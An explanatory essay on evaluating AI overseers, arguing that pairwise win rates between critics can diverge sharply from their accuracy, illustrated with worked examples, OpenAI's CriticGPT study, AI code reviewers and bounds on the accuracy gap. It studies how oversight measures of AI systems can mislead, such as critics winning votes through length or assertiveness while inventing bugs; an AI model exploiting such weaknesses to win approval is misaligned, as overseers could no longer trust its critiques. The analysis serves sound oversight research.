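# What pairwise win rates can and cannot show about the quality of AI oversight

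## Overseers, accuracy and the pairwise win rate

An overseer is a person, an AI system or a team of both that judges whether an AI's output is sound. The output might be a computer program, a proof or an answer to a medical question. The overseer returns a verdict, sound or faulty, and often a critique, which is a written account of the faults. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the overseer of a deployed system is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

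AI systems increasingly produce work that the people checking it could not have done themselves. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising a system that may outperform its overseer at the task. The overseer has to be reliable even when it cannot reproduce the reasoning it is reviewing, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats this requirement as central to the problem. Most proposed methods are still experimental. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

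People who build overseers need to know whether a new one is better than an old one. The obvious measure is accuracy, which is how often the overseer's verdict is right. Experimenters often report a pairwise win rate instead. They show raters the work of two overseers on the same item and count how often the raters prefer each. A win rate measures raters' preferences, so relating it to accuracy requires further assumptions.

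### Scoring an overseer against known answers

Accuracy is the share of items on which an overseer's verdict is correct. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that critique other models' responses, defines it this way and has a separate score for picking the better of two responses. Suppose an overseer reads 200 programs, 80 of which contain a fault.

| | Overseer flags it | Overseer passes it | Total |
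|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Sound programs | 18 | 102 | 120 |

The overseer gets 60 + 102 = 162 verdicts right, an accuracy of 81%. Its sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs that it flags, is 60/80, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, is 18/120, or 15%. Accuracy combines the two according to the mix of items:

accuracy = (share faulty × sensitivity) + (share sound × (1 − false-alarm rate))

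which comes to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.81. Give the same overseer a pile in which only one program in ten is faulty and its accuracy rises to 84%, though it has become no better at anything. A rubber stamp that passes every program would score 90% on that pile and catch nothing.

Real critics can behave almost like the rubber stamp. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that checks its own reasoning as it works. One version, trained on examples but not yet with reinforcement learning, gave the right verdict on 98.8% of correct answers (a false-alarm rate of 1.2%) but on only 11.4% of wrong ones (its sensitivity). If four answers in five were correct, that critic would have an accuracy of 81%, the same as the overseer in the table that catches three faults in four.

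### Why experimenters turn to comparisons

All these measures need an answer key, which tends to be missing where oversight matters most. If people could readily tell which programs were faulty, they would have little use for a better overseer. More research doesn't reliably produce a key either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The model is old, but people checking a better one would still have to spot occasional errors from a system they know is usually right, and those errors would, if anything, be rarer and harder to see.

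Some methods can partly substitute for an answer key. An experimenter can plant faults so that the correct verdict is known, but the planted faults may not resemble natural ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance from partial labels, given by experts who cannot say which answer is right but can rule out an answer within their own field.

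A stronger model can also replace the answer key. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) used GPT-5.4 this way and found that it agreed with the verdicts of eight weaker critics 88% to 96% of the time. One of the eight, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but reached 95% agreement as a critic. The paper takes this as support for the idea that finding errors is easier than answering, which may well be right. However, the stronger model's mistakes affect the agreement rate, and a single agreement rate, like a single accuracy figure, doesn't show how the critic did on faulty and sound answers separately.

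A pairwise comparison doesn't need an answer key. The rater, a person or model that compares two overseers' outputs, only has to decide which is better. This suits critiques, since two good critiques of the same program can have hardly a sentence in common. It also removes some noise, because raters who would give the same critique different scores may still agree on which of two critiques is better. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared critiques side by side in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* for this reason, explaining that human ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. Comparison doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, though, since a rater who cannot tell whether a program is faulty may also be unable to tell whether a critique of it is correct.

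### What a win rate averages over

The win rate of overseer A against overseer B is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer A's output to B's, under a stated rule for ties. Leaving ties aside, the quantity that an experiment estimates is

W(A, B) = the average, over items *x*, outputs *a* from A and outputs *b* from B, of P(a rater prefers *a* to *b*, given *x*)

That average depends on the items, A's outputs, B's outputs and the raters. The experimenter chooses some of these and is given others. For example, a company might supply the items from its own product and the raters from its usual pool of contractors.

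Overseer A is the one from the earlier table, and 40% of the programs are faulty. Suppose raters prefer A's critique to B's on 70% of the faulty programs and on 40% of the sound ones, where A's false alarms irritate them. A's win rate is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%. Each further row below changes one of the four factors and keeps the others the same.

| Change | A preferred on faulty items | A preferred on sound items | Win rate of A |
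|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| Items: only 10% of programs are faulty | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| A's outputs: no critique longer than three comments | 75% | 55% | 63% |
| Opponent: a weaker overseer, C, replaces B | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Raters: people who dislike long critiques | 50% | 30% | 38% |

Overseer A reaches the same verdicts in all five rows, so its sensitivity stays at 75% and its false-alarm rate at 15%. Its win rate, however, ranges from 38% to 72%, and in two of the rows it appears to be the worse overseer.

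The example above uses invented numbers, but its effects also occur in practice. The win rate can depend on which items are judged. McAleese and colleagues found that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% for planted ones.

The best evidence on how the choice of opponent affects results comes from tests of chat models rather than overseers. Comparing every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons for each judge, so popular benchmarks compare all models with one fixed opponent instead. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran every comparison and then checked how well each of the 22 models would have served as the fixed opponent. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking from each fixed opponent matched the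 ranking from all the comparisons. Tau is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from 0.96 for the best opponent to 0.82 for the worst.

The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts can't show which of the other models is better. Overall, the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Nothing in the explanation for o3 is specific to chat models, so a win rate against a very strong or very weak overseer probably has the same weakness.

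### Other quantities called a win rate

Oversight papers also use "win rate" for quantities that have little to do with preferences between overseers. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, and a debater's win rate is how often the judge sides with it. The judge is the overseer, so this win rate measures how persuasive the debater is, and it can be high because the judge falls for bad arguments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for how often an overseer beats a model trying to defeat it in games whose rules define the winner.

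### The mathematical case for win rates

Although the pairwise win rate varies this much with what goes into it, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make a good case in *Preference learning made easy* that every other evaluation is worse grounded for someone who has only comparison data. They study training generative models on human preferences, but an overseer that writes critiques produces data of the same form, an item with two outputs and a label for the preferred one. They impose two conditions on methods that turn such data into a single score for a model, so that the score respects the data.

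Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with one item, one output from the model and one from its opponent. It requires the score to equal *h*(*p*), where *p* is the probability that raters prefer the model's output and *h* is a fixed, strictly increasing function. Without this property, a model could score higher by producing an output that raters like less.

Prevalence-consistency requires that a score weight everything in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model writes one kind of critique 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, its score must be 0.8 times the score for the first kind plus 0.2 times the score for the second. The same must hold for mixtures of items and for mixtures of the opponent's outputs.

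The theorem is that a score meets both conditions if and only if it is the average of *h*(*p*) over the items, the model's outputs and the opponent's outputs. When *h* leaves *p* unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. The proof is that any set of items and outputs is a mixture of single cases. The first condition fixes the score of each case and the second fixes how to add up the scores, so only the choice of *h* remains open.

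The choice of *h* can change which overseer ranks higher. Suppose two overseers face the same opponent on two equally common items. Raters prefer the first overseer's critique with probability 0.99 on one item and 0.30 on the other, and they prefer the second overseer's critique with probability 0.70 on both. The ordinary win rates are 64.5% and 70%, so the second overseer leads. If *h* is instead the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the scale on which the widely used Bradley-Terry model measures strength, the averages are 1.87 and 0.85, and the first overseer leads. Both scores satisfy the theorem, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

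The conditions also exclude some scores that a person in charge of oversight might want. Judging an overseer by its worst item breaks prevalence-consistency, because a minimum is not an average. Counting a critique of a security hole for more than a critique of a typo breaks preference-consistency, because the same preference probability would earn different scores on different items. (An experimenter can get part of the way back by putting more security holes among the items.)

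The larger gap is between preference and truth, because both conditions take the raters' preferences as given. If raters always choose the longer critique, the win rate computed from their choices meets both conditions but measures length. Accuracy fails the first condition because it depends on which outputs are faulty, and the comparison data do not contain that information. Zhang and Ranganath say explicitly that their result concerns evaluation on preference data alone. It implies that someone who has only comparisons should report some form of win rate, but it gives no grounds for thinking that the preferred overseer is right more often. Showing that requires separate evidence about how the raters' choices relate to the faults.

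Even a large and careful study can lack such evidence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose organisers added one AI-written review to each of 22,977 submitted papers. Authors and committee members could then rate their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2. These were ratings rather than pairwise votes, and the reviews judged research papers rather than AI outputs, but the problem is the same. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, on identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

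In a separate test, the team planted 783 faults in published papers, one at a time. The AI system caught 64% of them, while a model working from a single prompt caught 43%. The readers may be right that the AI reviews were better at finding errors, but this test cannot confirm it because no human reviewers took it.

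## A study that reported both numbers: CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran the comparison that the AAAI-26 test left out. They gave human and AI reviewers code with the same planted bugs, recorded how often each caught them, and asked raters whose critiques were better. Their AI reviewer, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code. Newer models have long overtaken it, but the study shows in detail how a win rate and a count of faults can diverge.

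OpenAI wanted to use the critic in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method it used to train ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people overlook bugs, the training rewards buggy code.

### How raters compared the critiques

The programs came from ChatGPT's answers to real coding requests. Contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. A second set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed.

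Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique. They could run the code and consult manuals.

A rater then saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, together with a description of the known bug. The rater scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

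- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it cover all the clear and severe problems? (The paper calls this comprehensiveness.)
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain an invented bug?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other three?

The preference rates are calculated from these scores. Four critiques with overall scores of 6, 5, 5 and 2 form six pairs. Five pairs have a winner, and the tied pair counts as half a win for each critique. A win of 6 against 5 counts as much as a win of 6 against 2. The researchers also summarised the preference rates as Elo scores, which put all the critics on one scale.

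Describing the bug to the raters was sensible because they didn't have to find it themselves. However, both test sets contained only programs with known bugs. The study therefore measured something close to sensitivity, but it could not measure the false-alarm rate on sound programs, which is needed to calculate accuracy. Instead, it measured how often critiques of faulty programs also included complaints about things that weren't wrong.

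### Preferences and bugs caught

On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time, and the models also caught many more of the bugs. This was true of both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique.

McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques to see why they did worse. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. The next was that some contractors didn't know the Python libraries involved, and the last was that some bugs were hard. They add that other people could surely outperform the models, so the result applies to these contractors rather than to human reviewers in general.

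The margins were smaller on natural bugs. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error on each side. The last column of the table gives the more usual 95% intervals, assuming roughly normal errors.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate of the first | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
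| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

For all three win rates, even the wider intervals lie above 50%. Part of the fall from over 80% to 63% probably comes from how the researchers chose the natural bugs. A person had already caught each one, so they were bugs that people tend to notice, and the human critiques were comprehensive more often on this set. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs. Before the researchers added a search step, training had improved it over ChatGPT more on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

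CriticGPT's win rates also call for caution because its reward model was trained to predict contractors' overall ratings of critiques, and the win rates come from overall ratings by the same kind of contractor. A high win rate therefore partly shows that the training worked as intended. The bug counts are better evidence that CriticGPT is a good critic, although the researchers used them to guide development.

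### What the overall preference hides

The scores on individual questions show a weakness that the overall preference leaves out. The models' critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than those written by people. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as "quite high".

Finding more faults and inventing more faults went together. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to include a false one, and the models that invented bugs more often were also better at catching real ones. The researchers could even adjust the balance without retraining the model. Their search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques of a program and kept the one with the highest value of

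reward-model score + *m* × number of passages criticised

A larger *m* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more spurious complaints. The standard version of CriticGPT used a middle setting, at which it criticised about four passages per program. Its 62.8% win rate is for that setting, and another value of *m* would have given a different critic with a different win rate.

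When raters give a single overall preference, they have to decide how many invented bugs they would accept for each real one. The researchers explained why they asked separate questions by comparing a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that offers two minor quibbles and no errors. They told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, but each rater still had to decide how much each quality counted. Someone who will check every comment anyway might be more willing to accept a few false ones than someone with two hundred programs to get through.

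The results for human-AI teams show how much the overall figure can leave out. Contractors on these teams started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and far more comprehensive than those of people working alone. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of unassisted people. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious complaints than the model alone did at any setting.

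This advantage does not show up in the win rates. Against unassisted people, the teams won 60.4% of comparisons and CriticGPT alone won 62.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Anyone choosing between the two on these figures would see no reason to include a human, even though the human was removing false claims.

### Where the raters agreed

The appendix reports that two contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was lowest on ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code with no bug description, and considerably higher on planted bugs, where raters knew what to look for.

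The study therefore measured the benefits of a longer critique more reliably than its drawbacks. A rater could check a real catch against the description, but had to work out independently whether any other complaint was justified. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. If raters tended to accept plausible invented bugs as real, the study understated how often the models invented bugs and probably overstated their win rates.

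The disagreement may also have affected training. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poorer reward model.

### How the results were reported

The 63% figure refers to two different comparisons. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. Both are right, since the paper's appendix gives 62.8% for the first comparison and 62.7% for the second.

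The coincidence made it easy to explain the figure wrongly. OpenAI attributed CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to its having fewer nitpicks. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the 63% preference over human critiques and gave fewer nitpicks as part of the reason. But the human critiques had far fewer nitpicks than CriticGPT's, so raters preferred CriticGPT to humans despite its nitpicks.

The announcement's opening contains a more serious slip. OpenAI wrote that people who use CriticGPT to review code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The evidence, given further down, is that a second trainer preferred the assisted person's critique more than 60% of the time. A reader could easily take "outperform" to mean that assisted people found more bugs in 60% of cases, or reached the right verdict more often, but the 60% figure shows neither. The separate scores partly support the claim,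 since assisted people wrote more comprehensive critiques, but those critiques also contained more invented bugs. It would have been accurate to write that raters preferred the assisted critiques 60% of the time.

The heise online article *CriticGPT* changed the meaning further by claiming that people using the tool perform "60 percent better". A 60% win rate can result from either a tiny difference in quality or a large one.

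### Two tests closer to accuracy

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on a large sample of ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

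This is good evidence that the critic drew attention to problems people had missed, but it doesn't show that people with the critic find four times as many errors. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, whereas the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had reported problems in half of the answers, the 24% would be 12% of the whole sample. There was also no answer key, and a confident critique can lead a reviewer to see a fault that isn't there. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the tool, noting that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

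The study's one direct test of human accuracy is in the appendix. The researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Some also saw AI critiques of both solutions, but the critiques made no significant difference to how often people chose correctly.

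The test used an early critic without the search procedure, and the problems were so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a passing solution. The researchers suspect that a single critique used too little computation to spot the remaining bugs. A better critic might well have helped. Still, the critic's advantage disappeared in the only experiment in the paper that scored people's verdicts against known answers.

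The researchers also warned that style influences preference rates, so these rates may overestimate a model's performance, and that planted bugs are quite different from natural ones. They acknowledged that the programs were short and that the study did not look at complex bugs spread across many lines. They did not test whether critic-assisted ratings lead to a better model after training, although producing a better model was the purpose of the project. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

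### Critics in real code review

OpenAI's next generation of code reviewers dealt with the trade-off more explicitly. Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's creators, returned to the subject with new colleagues at the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), they write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code. They also deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making, on their account, when this quantity is positive:

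P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real catch saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equal to losing twenty minutes. The reviewer should then comment only when it is at least 37.5% likely to be right. If checking takes no time and the harm from a false alarm falls to five minutes, the threshold drops to about 8%. The first case roughly resembles reviewing for people, and the second resembles checking code automatically during training, where Trębacz and colleagues consider an over-sensitive critic acceptable. The same critic could comment too often for people and too rarely for training, and a single win rate would not show this.

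Companies now often judge these tools by what developers do with the comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. At Anthropic, AI agents review nearly every proposed code change (a "pull request"). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers there marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, and that the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

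Results from public projects have been less favorable. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, with data up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. This difference doesn't measure accuracy, however. Of 383 unadopted AI suggestions the researchers examined, 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the developer had applied a different fix, so the AI may well have found a real problem.

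These measures come from people doing real work, which is an advantage over paid comparisons. But they cover only the comments a reviewer made, so they can't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. A bug may also remain after the comment about it is marked as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem.

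Recent tests with known answers report errors on faulty and correct programs separately, which the CriticGPT study could not do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that current AI reviewers wrongly accepted only about 1% of programs. Asking them for explanations and fixes as well as a verdict raised their false-alarm rate by 5.4 percentage points and made no clear difference to wrong acceptances, which were already so rare that there was little room to reduce them.

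The trade-off seen with CriticGPT also appears with harder faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested an AI auditor on faulty programs that had already passed their visible tests. Over eight readings of each program, the auditor flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Dong then added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The share of programs flagged rose by 30.9 percentage points for faulty programs and 20.7 points for correct ones.

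## How a win rate relates to a difference in accuracy

If raters prefer overseer A to overseer B, we need assumptions about the items and the raters to conclude that A is right more often. These assumptions are easier to state if we call an item discordant when exactly one overseer reaches the correct verdict, and concordant when both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose raters prefer A in more than half of all comparisons. Chance aside, it follows that A is the more accurate overseer if four things are true:

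1. Every item has one correct verdict, sound or faulty.
2. On discordant items, raters prefer the overseer that is right.
3. On concordant items, raters favour neither overseer.
4. The test items resemble the work that the overseers will check, including in the share that is faulty.

The derivations below are the author's own, except where they name a source, and need only elementary probability.

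### When all four premises hold

Let *a* be the share of items on which only A is right and *b* the share on which only B is right. Items that both get right add the same amount to both accuracies, so the accuracy gap (A's accuracy minus B's) is *a* − *b*.

Raters give A every vote on the items that only A gets right and no votes on those that only B gets right. They split the rest evenly, either by choosing at random or by declaring ties that count as half a win each. A's win rate is therefore

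W = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + gap/2

If A is right on 85% of items and B on 75%, A wins only 55% of comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives gap = 2W − 1, so a win rate of 63%, about what CriticGPT achieved against human reviewers, would require a gap of 26 points. Because A's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, B's would have to be 74% or lower. If B is known to be right on 80% of items, a win rate of 63% means that at least one of the formula's premises is false.

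The formula depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, not on their size. A win rate of 55% could mean that A alone is right on 10% of items and B alone on none, or that the figures are 30% and 20%. Two reviewers can therefore differ a great deal in what they catch and still have similar accuracy. In the survey about AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, Biswas and colleagues found signs that AI and human reviewers each miss points the other would catch. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

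Medical statisticians use a similar formula when they compare each treated patient with each untreated one and count a win if the treated patient did better. *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) shows that, when outcomes are either good or bad, the share of wins minus the share of losses equals the difference in success rates. If the success rate is 85% with treatment and 75% without, treated patients win 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of pairs, lose 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25% and tie in the other 67.5%. Splitting the ties evenly gives 55% again, even though each pair is two different patients rather than two verdicts on one item. Trial investigators have the advantage of knowing how each patient fared, whereas a rater has to work out which overseer is right.

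A modest gap is also hard to detect from votes. Suppose two overseers check 1,000 programs, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 120 |
| A wrong | 60 | 120 |

A's accuracy is 82% and B's is 76%, so the gap is 6 points and A's win rate is 53%. With one vote per program, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, which barely separates the result from 50%. Most of the noise comes from the 820 concordant programs, where the raters are in effect choosing at random. A has a clear lead on the 180 discordant programs, winning 120 votes, or 67%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

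### When raters have a favourite on concordant items

Now suppose that raters like how A presents its critiques and choose A on 65% of the concordant programs. A receives all 120 votes on the programs that only it got right and 533 of the 820 votes on the concordant programs, for a win rate of 65.3%. Anyone who still assumed an even split on the concordant programs would infer an accuracy gap of about 31 points, when the real gap is 6.

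If we swap the 120 and the 60, B alone is right on 120 programs and A alone on 60, so A is now 6 points less accurate than B. A still wins 59.3% of comparisons, with 60 + 533 votes. Both examples break only premise 3, but the win rate makes the better overseer's lead look far too large in the first and puts the worse overseer ahead in the second.

A general formula separates the two influences. If D is the share of items that are discordant and *s* is A's share of the votes on concordant items, then

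W = 1/2 + gap/2 + (1 − D) × (*s* − 1/2)

In the example, accuracy moves the win rate by 3 points and the raters' taste moves it by 12.3. The less accurate overseer would win most comparisons with any share of the concordant votes above 53.7%, which is well below the 65% in the example.

The problem gets worse as overseers improve. If A is right on 98% of items and B on 96%, at most 6% of items can be discordant. The accuracy gap adds 1 point to A's win rate, while winning 65% of the concordant votes adds at least 14. Unless raters' other preferences also weaken, win rates between very good overseers will mostly reflect those preferences rather than accuracy.

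A rater's preference between two overseers that are both correct can reflect a substantive difference. For example, both might correctly call a program faulty when one has found the real bug and the other has imagined one. The item is concordant because the verdicts are both correct, but the rater has good reason to prefer the critique that found the real bug.

A study of scientific reviewing shows how the significance of criticisms and the evidence for them can outweigh correctness. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper. They judged 92.3% of the best human reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 86.2% of GPT-5.2's. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct,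 highly significant and well supported by evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewers. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best human reviewer in 48.6% of cases and the worst in 73.4%.

These percentages count a draw as a win for GPT-5.2, so they are not win rates in the usual sense. The correctness figure is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were right. It ignores faults the reviewer missed, so it is not an accuracy rate. GPT-5.2 could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Even so, a scientist could sensibly prefer the reviewer that was wrong more often if its correct points mattered more.

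In other cases, presentation seems to determine people's preferences. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared two sets of comments on short stories about disability. GPT-4o, by then an old model, wrote one set, and the researchers compiled the other from disabled people's own comments. Just over a hundred disabled participants, who were told that both sets came from AI, rated the comments sentence by sentence and agreed with the two sets about equally. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. Splitting the undecided evenly gives the AI a win rate of 60%, which would mean an accuracy gap of about 20 points under the four premises. The paper suggests that participants found the AI's comments clearer or better formatted. The study was small and had no answer key, so the sets may have differed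 in quality in ways the participants didn't notice.

A much larger set of votes comes from Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous chat models. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 of these votes from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and they estimated the effects of accuracy, style and model on the votes. Accuracy mattered most, but mainly in separating bad answers from passable ones. Other things being equal, a typical user chose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 73% of the time, but chose one scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time.

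Length mattered about as much as the difference between a score of 7 and a perfect score. At equal accuracy, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Adding the two effects on the scale the researchers used implies that an answer scored 7 would beat a perfect one about 52% of the time if it were longer by that amount.

Users also varied in how much they valued accuracy, and on the main estimate 16% gave it no weight. The data fitted equally well if 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers, but such a preference is hard to believe and may partly reflect mistakes by the AI judge. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI judge rescore a sample, the two judges put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). Errors in the scores would make users seem less sensitive to accuracy than they are. The votes were also on chat answers,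 and raters whose job is to compare critiques may well take more care.

The same study has a result close to the swapped example. The researchers simulated a service that knows each user's tastes and picks the most suitable of ten models' answers. Its predicted win rate against a service that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro was 65%, yet the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini. This shows how a system can win by a wide margin while relying on weaker models, although the votes were simulated and a benchmark average doesn't measure the accuracy of the particular answers.

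Length is one of several features that can affect votes in this way. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. The second finding also casts doubt on premise 2, because an assertive overseer could win votes on items it got wrong.

### The range of gaps that a win rate allows

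Readers of a published win rate usually don't know how the raters voted on concordant items. If premises 1 and 2 hold, each item has a correct verdict, and raters always side with the overseer that is right on discordant items. The accuracy gap then has a definite range, even if nothing is known about the other votes.

If A's win rate is *w*, the items that only A gets right can make up at most *w* of the total, because A wins every one of them. The items that only B gets right can make up at most 1 − *w*. The gap is largest when A wins only on the first kind of item and B is never alone in being right. It is smallest when the reverse is true. Therefore

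*w* − 1 ≤ gap ≤ *w*

If A's win rate is 63%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 37 points lower than B's to 63 points higher. It is 63 points higher if A alone is right on 630 of 1,000 items and raters choose B on the rest, where both are right or both are wrong. It is 37 points lower if B alone is right on 370 items and raters choose A on the rest, where again both are right or both are wrong.

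The range always spans 100 points and includes zero. Even a win rate of 99% is compatible with A being one point less accurate than B. The extreme cases are unrealistic, but ruling them out requires information that the win rate doesn't contain. If raters also misjudge some discordant items, the range is even wider.

Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions together confine an unknown quantity to a range that more data of the same kind can't narrow to a single value. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study the related problem of finding how common a property is, such as toxicity in a collection of texts, when the only evidence is labels from AI models. If nothing restricts the models' errors, any share from 0% to 100% fits the labels, since the labels might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that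 toxic texts receive at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones doesn't help, because both could still receive the same number.

More labels don't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a valid 95% confidence interval for the share must run from 0% to 100% at least nine times in ten. Win rates have the same limitation. A million votes could establish that A's win rate is 63.0% without narrowing the range of possible accuracy gaps.

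Recording the overseers' verdicts is a much better way to narrow the range. If there are only two possible verdicts and one is correct, the discordant items are exactly those on which the overseers disagree, so an experimenter can identify them without an answer key.

Suppose the verdicts differ on 18% of items, as in the earlier example. The gap then can't be more than 18 points in either direction. With an overall win rate of 63%, its value depends on how often raters chose A on the other 82%:

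| A's share of votes on concordant items | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| 55% | +17.8 points |
| 60% | +9.6 points |
| 65% | +1.4 points |
| 70% | −6.8 points |
| 75% | −15.0 points |

The rate of disagreement limits the difference in accuracy to between −18 and +18 points, and an overall win rate of 63% is compatible with every difference in that range.

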